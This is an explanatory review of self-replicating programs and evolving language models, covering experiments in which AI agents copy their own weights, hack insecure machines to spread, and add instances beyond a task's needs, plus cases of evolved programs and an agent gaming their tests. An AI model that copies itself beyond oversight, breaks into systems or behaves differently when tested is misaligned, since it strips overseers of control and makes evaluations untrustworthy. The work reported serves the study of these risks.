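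In a second test, they also rewarded programs for performing any of nine logical operations, by letting them execute more of their code and so reproduce faster. Lenski's group had earlier used this reward scheme to evolve complex functions. Each of the 58 replicators of length 15 started ten populations of 10,000 programs, which evolved for 10,000 generations. All 58 evolved at least one function in at least one run, and most evolved several. The standard hand-written ancestor of the same length did worst. Only one of its ten populations evolved any functions, and that one evolved two. With the reward, code unrelated to copying could bring a net reproductive benefit, and almost any replicator could evolve such code.

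Each of these replicators arose in a single random draw, whereas Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let random programs rewrite one another. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in BFF, a language with only ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite any part of itself, and then separated the halves. Although nothing scored the programs, self-replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in 40 percent of 1,000 runs.

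Switching off mutation made little difference to how often this happened. Replicators also did not usually seem to be present from the start, since only 3 of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds ended in a takeover. That count misses some early replicators, because a new one can disappear before it spreads. When the researchers planted a working replicator, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 percent of the time. They concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

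*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google team, revised that explanation. The earlier study had detected replicators by how well the whole population compressed, which reveals them only after they have spread. Knierim and colleagues tested individual programs and found that an interacting population went through an average of about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. They compared this with random searches without interaction. One search generated a completely new program each time, and another mutated existing programs, changing about one byte in a hundred per step. The table gives the average number of programs each search needed.

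| Mix of byte values | New random programs | Gradual mutation |
|---|---|---|
| all values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| the mix that interacting programs write shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| half instructions, half values that do nothing | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| the same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The value 64 makes it easier to line up the original with the place where the copy should go, because each program is 64 bytes long. Random search therefore beats interaction only when the mix of bytes is favourable, and the researchers supplied that mix. Interaction is still necessary for a replicator to spread, since an isolated program has nothing to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues blocked interactions that combined previously copied pieces into larger ones, replicators still appeared but did not take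 over.

Whether replicators arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw none arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest replicator they could write in it was 60 bytes long, and a variant of the language designed to allow a shorter one still needed 25 bytes. Replicators planted in either version often took over. The researchers suspect that the length of a language's shortest possible replicator strongly affects how likely one is to arise by chance.

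### When complexity rises all the same

Adding code to a program can speed up copying enough to outweigh the extra instructions it has to copy. Tierra's ancestor spends ten steps on each instruction it copies, partly because after every one it checks whether it has finished and jumps back to the start of its copying loop. At the end of a run of 15 billion steps, Ray found a program that copied three instructions before each check and jump, a technique programmers call unrolling the loop. This reduced the work to six steps per instruction. The program's copying method was more elaborate than its ancestor's, but the whole program was only 36 instructions long.

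Williams, in *Evolution of Tail-Call Optimization in a Population of Self-Hosting Compilers*, argues that plain copiers have little room to improve. A good copier takes time proportional to its length, so the main way to improve it is to shorten it. Williams instead built programs that reproduce by compiling their own source code. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, and here the translated program is itself a compiler. If a compiler produces more efficient code, its offspring run faster and so reproduce faster. A longer compiler can be worthwhile if it saves more time than its extra code takes to compile.

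The improvement that evolved was a more efficient way to handle some function calls. When one function calls another, the program normally saves its place so that it can return later. If the call is the last thing the function does, there is nothing to return to, and a compiler that detects this can omit the saving step. The ancestor lacked this optimisation, while the best descendants had two additional tests that applied it in different situations. Williams measured the computation needed for reproduction by counting returns, which fell from 551 to 183. In 81 of 100 runs, a program with both tests evolved within 100 generations. In about a third of those runs, the two tests first arose in separate lineages and came together when two programs exchanged code.

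This shows that self-replicating programs can become more complex, but Williams did not select on copying alone. Every ten generations, the fitness measure switched between reproductive efficiency and complexity, measured by the number of tests the program actually used. Each optimisation began with a mutation that added code and made reproduction less efficient, and became useful only after another mutation removed part of that code. New types usually appeared while complexity was rewarded and took over while efficiency was rewarded. Selection for efficient copying thus favoured the more complex program once it existed, but the experiment does not show that this selection alone would have produced it.

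Parasites can make complexity advantageous even with no outside reward. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, studied this in Stringmol, a system in which programs copy one another rather than themselves. A parasite in Stringmol is a program that others copy but that cannot copy them in return. It needs no copying code, so it can be short and quick to copy. In earlier experiments where any program could meet any other, parasites soon drove whole populations extinct. The 2021 experiments put programs on a grid where they could interact only with neighbours, so replicators could spread into empty space ahead of the parasites, but 12 of the 20 populations still died out.

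In the eight that survived, replicators at first mostly became shorter. They also evolved to overwrite themselves with their own code before copying a partner. This seemingly wasteful step added a fixed delay to every copy, which reduced the advantage of being short. For example, if a parasite takes 20 steps to copy and a replicator takes 60, adding 60 steps to both reduces the parasite's speed advantage from 3 times to 1.5 times.

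In the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, later replicators tested their partners before copying them. A replicator handed control to its partner and copied it only if the partner's code handed control back. Short parasites lacked the code to do this. One of these replicators took 262 steps to copy its own kind, compared with 230 for the hand-written ancestor, but it spread because it kept parasites out. New parasites then evolved from mutated replicators and inherited the code needed to pass the test, and replicators evolved further tests in response. At one point only 323 of 5,671 reactions involved parasitism. With parasites so rare, the defences mostly just slowed copying, so the replicators lost them and parasites returned.

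Resistance to mutation is a simpler kind of advantage. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran random programs written for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and saw several generations of replicators replace one another. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) used 32-byte Z80 programs to investigate why in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. The earliest replicators filled the whole program with a chain of instructions that copied two bytes at a time. Later ones used a single instruction that copies a block of memory, which left most of the 32 bytes free. These compact replicators were more likely to keep working after a mutation, and they eventually took over even when selection acted only on copying. The free space would have been a disadvantage in Tierra, but here every program had the same length.

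The researchers also rewarded programs that used that space to evaluate polynomials such as x² + 1. In most runs, a program that did this correctly had a 70 to 100 percent chance of being chosen to interact with another program in that round, and the chance was higher if it took fewer steps. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance. Being chosen only gave a program an opportunity to reproduce, and it still had to copy itself. The number of polynomials solved fell while the early replicators spread, because they had no room for other code, and rose again after the compact ones took over. The reward also sped up that takeover.

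The reward mattered more when a compact replicator was harder to build. Cicala and colleagues removed the block-copying instruction and similar instructions, so a compact replicator needed a loop that copied one byte at a time. Such replicators consistently took over when the reward was present, but without it they had not fully replaced the early type after ten million rounds.

In another version of the experiment, the system copied programs exactly, so they needed no copying code. With all 32 bytes available for calculation, these programs solved more of the harder polynomials than the ones that had to copy themselves.

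## Language models that copy themselves

A program in Tierra reproduces by copying a few dozen instructions. An AI agent has far more to copy, since its weights may fill a hundred gigabytes and its scaffold is a separate program. To reproduce, it has to copy both to another computer, install the software they need and start them running. Since 2024, several groups have tested whether agents can do this without help. Hintze has also tested whether language models that reproduce can evolve.

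### Tests of copying

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B ("70B" means 70 billion weights). They connected each model to a simple scaffold and told it to replicate itself on the same computer. A trial succeeded if a separate copy, with its own model and scaffold, was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten, and neither ever refused. In three trials, Llama did not work out what a copy needs. In one of these, it started a dummy program in place of the copy's language model.

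Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models a harder task in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The models had to install the copy in a separate container, a sealed-off environment that behaves like another computer. The agents had valid login details for the container but had to discover for themselves that some necessary software was missing. Eleven models succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best two succeeded seven times. One model with about 14 billion weights, small enough for a personal computer, succeeded three times.

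In the follow-up, the researchers checked a copy by sending it a greeting. A reply does not prove that the copy can reproduce, which the strict definition of self-replication requires, although a copy with the same files should be able to do whatever its parent can. The 2024 paper has more direct evidence from an extra test, in which the researchers asked the agent to copy itself and then tell the copy to do the same. Both models managed this at least once, but the paper gives no success rate.

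In these trials, the researchers supplied the hardware and the access. An agent acting alone would have to obtain both. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, a benchmark that tests the necessary skills one at a time. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

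An agent's scores on separate tasks can overstate its ability to complete them in sequence. If an agent had a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. The institute also warns that its tasks are simplified, and that an agent in the real world would have to complete the whole sequence undetected.

### A chain of copies

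Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers placed an agent on one machine, next to a deliberately insecure test machine. The agent had to break into the test machine, transfer a set of weights and a scaffold to it, and start them. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

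| Model doing the copying | Weights it copied | Runs | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | its own | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | its own | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | its own | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6 27B | its own | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | those of Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | those of Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | those of Qwen3.5 122B | 47 | 0 |
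| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | those of Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen's rather than replicating themselves. The high figure for Opus 4.6 still matters as a forecast, because openly available models, whose weights can be copied, tend to catch up with the leading commercial ones.

Excluding refusals also raises the success rates. Qwen3.5 122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, and its success rate across all 124 was 7 percent.

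Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could reproduce. They saved successful copies of Qwen3.5 122B and ran them on a second machine, then repeated the process with a third. The success rates were 9 and 6 percent, again without refusals. In a separate demonstration, they gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6 27B on a machine in Canada and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a machine in the United States and passed the prompt on. That copy produced another in Finland, which produced one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. These copies were fully viable offspring, although a single chain does not show how often one would succeed.

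For such a population to grow, each copy must on average produce more than one viable copy before someone removes it. At a success rate of 6 percent, that takes about 17 attempts. Targets would be much harder to find outside the laboratory. Each test machine had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agent did not have to search for its target. Each machine also had a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle is probably finding servers that are suitable, reachable and vulnerable.

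In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website instead of transferring its own. The result was the same because the two files were identical. If the agent's weights had changed since publication, however, a downloaded copy would not have inherited the change.

Language models that copy themselves may not need powerful processors for long. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe tests at Anthropic with cheap household devices in mind, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a more capable Chinese model, and models stronger than it completed the whole process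 in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. They estimate that a population on household devices would take days to double, compared with 8.5 seconds for the Slammer worm, but nobody could shut it down from a central point.

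### Copying without an instruction to copy

In all these tests, researchers told the agents to make copies. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Agents can also copy themselves as a means of completing another task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, asked agents to keep an online service available on a cluster of computers while an automated process kept shutting down instances of it. The agents ran as that service, so launching another instance meant copying the agent. Of 21 model configurations, 18 made copies in at least some trials. Only seven ever set up a separate deployment beyond the reach of the shutdowns, as the task required. Others kept adding instances that the process then removed. Claude Sonnet 4 went beyond three instances in 90 percent of its trials.

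This is weak evidence of any tendency to spread. Adding instances is routine when a service loses capacity, and the instructions told the agents to take whatever measures were appropriate. Most of the models also date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The experiment does show that an agent can copy itself without having its own goal to do so, and that it may make more copies than its task needs.

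### Five ways for a model to reproduce

An agent that transfers its weight file makes an exact copy, so the weights did not vary along the chain from Canada to India, and selection could not act on them.

Hintze compares this with four other ways a language model could reproduce. He ran experiments on three and only proposed the fourth.

| Mode | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of a copy | Result |
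|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | the exact weights | none | copying a file | reproduces but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | a string of text | errors in reciting the text | training a tiny model | whatever is under selection improves, and the rest decays |
| Mutating the weights | the altered weights | random changes to the weights | copying a file | dies out, stops mutating or stalls |
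| Teaching | a genome and part of the parent's knowledge | errors in reciting and learning | days on a powerful processor | the genome survives, but much knowledge does not |
| Copying, then fine-tuning | the weights and a collection of training text | changes to the text | one short training run | untested |

### A genome that trains its offspring

Hintze's models pass on a text description, called a genome, instead of their weights. As in von Neumann's scheme, the genome has two uses. A computer runs it as a program that builds and trains a new model. The genome is also the new model's training text, so the model learns to recite it. When prompted with the words "Let there be life!", the new model produces the genome for the next generation.

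A surrounding program called the box runs the code and records each model's output, but it never inspects a genome. It also blocks each model's access to its parent's weight file, so information can pass between generations only through the text. Mutations occur because the box picks each next character at random, using the probabilities the model assigns, so even a well-trained model outputs a wrong character now and then.

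To limit the computation needed, Hintze used models with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, which could only recite text. In a first lineage, he sampled 20 offspring genomes in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. The rest didn't work, because the genome was almost entirely code and nearly any change broke it. He then added about a thousand characters of comments, which the computer ignores when it runs the program, and the system produced heritable variation. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of that model's offspring inherited the change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those.

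Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial language model, wrote the original genome. Hintze gave other models a description of the box and asked each to write a genome. Five of nine leading models wrote one that produced grandchildren, as did two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 mostly smaller models he ran on his own computers succeeded. The provider's content filter blocked the same request to Opus 5.5, even though that model had already written every other program in the study.

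### Selection for accurate copying

To see whether selection could improve such a replicator, Hintze started with a deliberately bad one. He put the settings that control training, such as the size of the new model, into 48 lines of the genome that mutations could alter without breaking the program. With the initial settings, the model trained so poorly that only about 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies.

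The population held 100 models. In every generation, each model received the same amount of computation, spent part of it on its own training and used the rest to produce offspring, each of which took a fixed amount. The next generation was 100 models drawn at random from all the offspring, without any scoring. A model did well by copying itself accurately, which gave it more viable offspring, or by using less computation for training, which left more for reproduction.

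For the first few generations the population was close to failure, with only 7 to 12 of the 100 places holding a working model. After 16 generations, copy fidelity had reached 92 percent. Two mutations account for the rise, and every viable member of the last generation had inherited both. Each mutation deleted a line break, which merged two lines of settings into one that the program could not read, disabling both settings. The first mutation made the model slightly larger, and the second made each step of its training 2.5 times as big.

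This was a single population with a lot of room to improve, and it improved at copying. As the models copied themselves more accurately, they passed fewer new mutations to later generations, which fits the general tendency of selection to lower mutation rates.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Hintze drew parents in proportion to how little computation their training used, without regard to whether their offspring worked. A mutant then lost its settings and hardly trained at all, which gave it an excellent score. In generation 17 it took 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

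### What a lineage keeps

Genomes can also carry material unrelated to copying. Hintze followed three lineages, each with different extra material, for up to a few hundred steps. At each step he tested several offspring and continued with the best one, even if it was worse than its parent.

The first lineage carried a short story and was under selection for accurate copying that used little compute. The compute needed for a copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The model lost its attention layer along the way, the component that lets a language model relate words to one another. Reciting a fixed text does not require attention, because the model can store which character belongs at each position. The story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, and each deletion reduced the compute needed for later copies.

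In the second lineage, the genome contained 100 questions with answers, such as the capital of France, and the first model could answer all of them. Selection again depended only on copying. After 300 steps, mutations had damaged 26 of the lines, and the model answered 84 questions. Copying had not improved either.

The third lineage had to learn a simple game. Its genome included 64 letters that controlled a paddle, which had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The paddle's sensors have a gap in the middle, so one reading is not enough to distinguish a small block from a large one, and a perfect player needs to use its two bits of memory. The first controller scored 47.5 percent, about the same as a random one. The best possible controller without memory scores 77.5 percent. The lineage passed that level within 8 steps and played perfectly at step 107, after an hour and a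 quarter on one processor.

The language models could improve the controller while still copying themselves because Hintze had arranged for mutations to fall mainly in the controller. The training code showed each new model eight versions of the genome with a few controller letters changed at random. The model therefore learned to reproduce the copying machinery accurately and the controller less accurately, and about four of the 64 letters changed in each offspring. A mutation program with no language model improved the controller just as fast. The language model contributed reproduction and random changes but no insight into the game.

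Selection here depended only on performance in the game, and the copying machinery began to deteriorate. An early mutation roughly doubled the resources needed to make a copy. A later one damaged the code that varied the controller, so that it could no longer write three of the twelve letters. The lineage kept reproducing only because the procedure required the chosen offspring to work. In all three cases, selection preserved or improved the things it acted on, and mutations degraded the rest.

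### Mutating the weights

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation. Letting offspring inherit the weights, with small random changes, takes less. Hintze tested this by reversing the roles of text and weights. The model generates the text of a program that copies the model's weights and alters a few of them. An error in generating the text affects only one individual, because its offspring inherit its weights and generate their own text.

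The models had 10,761 weights. The text again included a controller for the block game, which determined how many offspring a model left. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The highest rate changed about one weight per copy. All populations started with a controller that handled half the blocks correctly.

None came near a perfect score. Average accuracy among working models rose to between 57 and 60 percent and stayed there. The best population reached 77 percent, with most of the gain early in its run. Meanwhile, fewer and fewer models worked. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. Lower rates slowed the decline but didn't produce better controllers.

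Most of the text was copying code, and a change to one weight can alter any part of what the model recites. A mutation that changed the text was therefore more likely to break the copying than to improve the controller. The lineage that mastered the game had avoided this problem because its mutations were almost entirely confined to the 64 letters.

Another twelve populations at the highest rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the same two-character change arose independently and turned the instruction that altered the weights into a comment, so the program copied the weights exactly. The exact copiers then took over, as the non-mutating type did in Avida, and the population could no longer adapt. These populations had become the first kind of copier in the table.

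Hintze tried to prevent this by giving any offspring identical to its parent a fitness of zero. He ran 80 more populations under that rule, and all of them died out. He leaves open whether a better design could protect the copying code while letting the rest of the model vary.

### Teaching, and model collapse

Except for the one with a list of facts, these tiny models had learned only their own genomes. A commercially useful language model has learned from trillions of words, which it cannot recite and which would not fit into a genome. To train offspring, it must therefore write the text they learn from.

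Language models trained only on their predecessors' output gradually lose rare knowledge, a process called model collapse. Suppose a rare fact appears on average once in every million passages a parent model generates, and the parent generates a million passages to train its child. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. If none does, the child cannot include it in the text for the grandchild, and the lineage loses it permanently. Common facts appear thousands of times and survive, so after several generations the descendants mainly reproduce what was most typical of the first model's writing. Hintze cites earlier research in which adding real data in each generation prevented model collapse, but a lineage trained only on its ancestors' output has no such data. In terms of Price's equation, the transmission term for rare knowledge is negative in every generation,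 and selection would have to make up for the loss.

Hintze measured one generation of teaching with Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. The model is too small to write a genome, so he trained it to recite one. The computer followed the genome's instructions to have the parent write a large body of text and then train a new network on it. This child had the same design as the parent but started from random weights. It learned the probability the parent gave to every possible next word, which gave it more information than the parent's chosen words alone. It also practised reciting the genome from time to time.

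After training on 2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the child reproduced the genome exactly in 11 of 16 attempts and produced a working variant in 2 more. Its general knowledge was much poorer. On seven standard tests, its margin over chance was about a third of its parent's, equivalent to scoring about 38 percent on a test where guessing gives 25 percent and the parent scores 65. It answered 28 of 100 factual questions, against the parent's 79. It kept half of the facts for which the parent's confidence was highest and a quarter of the others, as expected from model collapse.

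Some of the shortfall may come from the child's limited training rather than from collapse. The parent was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 18,000 times as many as the child, and a child with so little training would be weak even if nothing were missing from its training text. Hintze fitted curves to the results of children trained on different amounts of text. In the best fit, recovery levels off at about 41 percent, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it is unclear from these fits whether longer training would close the gap. The difference between the child's and the parent's next-word predictions does seem to approach a limit above zero.

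The experiment also did not establish a lasting lineage. Hintze trained one grandchild from a genome that a child had recited, but the grandchild had no viable offspring. The genome prescribed only 100 million tokens of training, and a child trained on that amount could not recite the genome well enough either.

Larger experiments currently take too much computing time. Producing the child with 2 billion tokens takes about two days on a rented data-centre processor or three on a high-end consumer graphics card. With 10 billion tokens, which Hintze's curves suggest would preserve about two thirds of the parent's factual knowledge, it would take 10 to 16 days. Producing a single generation of 100 such children would take one consumer card about four and a half years, even though the model is very small.

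### Copying, then fine-tuning

In the remaining mode, the model makes an exact copy of its weights and then fine-tunes the copy, training it further on a comparatively small collection of text. Offspring would inherit the weights and the collection, and each generation could change the collection before using it. Hintze calls this Lamarckian self-modification because descendants would inherit what their ancestors had learned.

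The most important mode is for a model to copy itself and then fine-tune the copy, because this avoids the problems of the other modes. Fine-tuning would make the offspring differ from its parent, which exact copying does not. Since the copy starts with everything the parent has learned, a large model would not have to train its offspring from scratch, and one fine-tuning run costs far less than training a new model. Fine-tuning would also do less damage than randomly mutating the weights. A capable model could select training text that was likely to be useful, so the variation would be directed as well as heritable.

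Parts of the method already exist. Hintze lists systems in which language models write text and are then fine-tuned on it, and others that breed populations of models, using fine-tuning as the source of mutation. He knows of none in which models inherit a collection of text, alter it and are selected based on the results.

The abilities a language model would need to reproduce itself are also beginning to appear together. The tiny models could evolve because they took little computation to rebuild, but they could not have written the code for their own reproduction. The smallest model that wrote a working genome for Hintze was Qwen3.6 27B, which has 45 times as many weights as the model in his teaching experiment. The same model copied itself across four machines in an experiment by Air and colleagues. This openly available model can therefore transfer its own weights and write a program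 that trains another model, but nobody has shown it doing both in a single cycle of reproduction.

Hintze's other results suggest two ways such a lineage could fail. First, selection for one skill might let the rest decay, as happened when the game-playing lineage damaged its own copying code. An agent that became worse at installing copies would leave fewer descendants, however much it had learned. Second, the frozen populations suggest that exact copiers would tend to take over, because a copy made without fine-tuning takes fewer resources and keeps all its parent's abilities. To prevent this, fine-tuned copies would have to gain a reproductive advantage quickly enough to make up for the resources spent on training.

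## How a fitness measure misdirects selection

One of Hintze's populations of language models died out with excellent scores because he had selected for models that took little computation to train rather than for working offspring. An outside process that selects variants can act only on their scores, so the intended goal affects the outcome only as far as the scores reflect it.

By Price's equation, when fitness depends on a score, selection improves the quality people want only to the extent that variants with more of that quality also tend to score higher.

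### Real quality and the exploitable part

Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + exploitable part

A candidate's score combines its quality with an exploitable part. Quality is how well the candidate serves the intended goal. The exploitable part is everything else that affects the score, such as luck on the test, a trick the test misses, or a style the judge likes. Suppose the qualities of 100 candidates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the score consisted of quality alone, the top scorer would have an expected quality of about 2.5.

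Now let the exploitable part vary too, independently of quality, along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), and the top score averages 2.5 × √(1 + s²). On average, quality accounts for the same share of that top score as of the variance, which is 1/(1 + s²). Multiplying the two gives the winner's expected quality:

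2.5 / √(1 + s²)

| Spread of the exploitable part (s) | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's exploitable part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |

The winner in the last row scores about three times as high as the winner in the first row but has about a third of the quality. A held-out test, which is never used for selection, can reveal this gap between score and quality if its errors are unrelated to those of the first test, but not if it has the same loophole. On a held-out test with unrelated errors, the candidate that scored 7.9 would average 0.8.

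A loophole in a fitness measure misdirects selection only when some candidates exploit it more than others, because selection depends on how candidates rank against each other. A measure can therefore work well for many generations and then fail when one variant finds a loophole.

Improving the measure helps more than testing more candidates. When the exploitable part of the score has a spread of s = 3, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's score from 7.9 to 12.2 but its quality only from 0.8 to 1.2. Halving that spread raises quality from 0.8 to 1.4 with 100 candidates. Without that change, reaching the same quality would take about 100,000 candidates.

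The calculation assumes that exploiting the measure doesn't reduce quality. If candidates with more of the exploitable part tend to be worse, selection can lower quality. With s = 3 and a correlation of −0.5 between the two parts, the covariance of quality and score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The winner's expected quality is then also about −0.5, so a candidate picked at random would be better on average.

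### The wrong trait or the wrong unit

Sometimes a fitness measure rewards the wrong trait. A commenter on an essay about selective breeding describes a Swedish researcher who wanted higher wheat yields and planted the biggest kernels each year. After five generations, each stalk bore six giant kernels. The commenter gives no source, but yield does depend on the number of kernels as well as their size.

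Yudkowsky's *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* (2007) describes breeders who wanted farms to produce more eggs but measured egg-laying per hen instead of per cage. In each generation, they bred from the hens that laid the most. Because hens on a farm share cages, a hen can lay more by taking food and space from her neighbours. Breeding from the best individual layers produced aggressive birds, and farmers had to clip their beaks or house them separately to stop them from pecking each other to death.

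Suppose, for example, that nine hens share a cage, and each bully lays 10 extra eggs a year but makes each of her eight neighbours lay 5 fewer. In any mixed cage, a bully lays 15 more eggs than a peaceful hen, so selection on individuals always favours bullies. In a cage of nine bullies, each hen gains 10 eggs and loses 40, so she lays 30 fewer than a hen in a peaceful cage.

In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred hens for egg production by scoring whole groups instead of individual hens and breeding from the best groups. Yudkowsky reports that average survival rose from 160 days to 348 in six generations, and egg mass per bird rose from 5.3 kilograms to 13.3. At 58 weeks, 20 percent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 percent of a control group and 89 percent of a commercial line with unclipped beaks.

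Such failures are not inevitable. One commenter points out that the experiment was meant to bring out this effect, and that hens live unusually close together. Breeders of cows, apples and wheat mostly ignore effects on neighbours, and their yields rise year after year. According to Yudkowsky, American milk output per cow doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again. Selecting on individual scores works when one animal's success does not come at another's expense. A process that breeds AI agents to work in teams could repeat the hen breeders' mistake if it kept the agents with the best individual records.

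### Manipulating the scorer

A variant can also raise its score by interfering with the scoring. An early example comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to find new concepts and to create and change other heuristics. Each heuristic had a numerical worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. Eurisko was more likely to reuse heuristics with a higher worth. One heuristic created this way looked for valuable discoveries that others had made and added its own name to the list of contributors, so its worth rose although it had discovered nothing. Lenat eventually had to prevent the program from modifying part of its own code.

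Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2020) collected similar accounts from researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In some, the measure rewarded the wrong trait. Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for speed, and some evolved into tall towers that moved quickly during the test by falling over. In others, the test itself was faulty. A system called GenProg evolved repairs for a program that was supposed to sort lists. The test checked only that the output was in order, so a version that returned an empty list passed. Another test compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. An evolved program deleted the file and produced no output, so the test found no difference.

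Self-replicating programs have evolved to behave differently under test. Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, wanted to study evolution without an increase in copying speed. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off, then began to rise again. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test environment's distinctive inputs. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, at random. Some of them therefore passed the test and then copied faster outside it.

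In Avida, random mutation produced organisms that reacted differently to the test inputs, and Ofria's procedure removed their competitors, without any part of the system understanding what a test is. When language models generate the variants, they can find such exploits by reading the test code. Lo and Zhao mention one case in which the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying agent, removed the markers a test relied on.

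### AI systems that design their successors

The best-of-100 calculation covers one round of selection, while Harris's model of self-designing AI systems covers an unlimited number. Each program proposes successors with fixed probabilities, and its fitness is the computing power that people give those successors. In this model, average fitness does not necessarily rise, and a program's own fitness does not determine whether its lineage survives.

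Which program's lineage takes over the population depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. If Z(t) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of a program has after t generations, the lineage exponent is the limit of Z(t)^(1/t) as t grows, which is the long-run growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage leads by 3 to 1. After five, B's lineage leads by 16 to about 15, and its share of the population then approaches 100 percent because its exponent is 2 and A's is 1.5.

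A program's lineage includes the lineages of all its successors, so a successor's exponent can equal its designer's but never exceed it. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and every program is equally likely to design a better or a worse successor. The first step changes fitness by 0.5, the next by 0.25 and so on, so fitness can approach 2 but not reach it. A program that comes from one better step and then one worse step has a fitness of 1.25, which is higher than the original's. But none of its descendants can reach 1.5, so its share shrinks toward zero. Only a program produced entirely by better steps keeps the original's exponent of 2.

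To guarantee progress, Harris assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, a condition called η-locking. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and produces only more locked copies. Under these assumptions, average fitness converges to f*, the highest level that any reachable program attains or approaches, and almost all of the population ends up close to f*.

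The proof compares growth rates. Suppose f* is 2 and η is 0.1. The group of locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiplies by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with a higher fitness lose at least a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so outside that group they multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The locked group therefore outgrows everything else, and the same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2.

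A weaker condition requires only that each program have a probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. That successor may design much worse programs, and average fitness can rise and fall forever. The condition guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least η × f*, which is 0.2 in this example.

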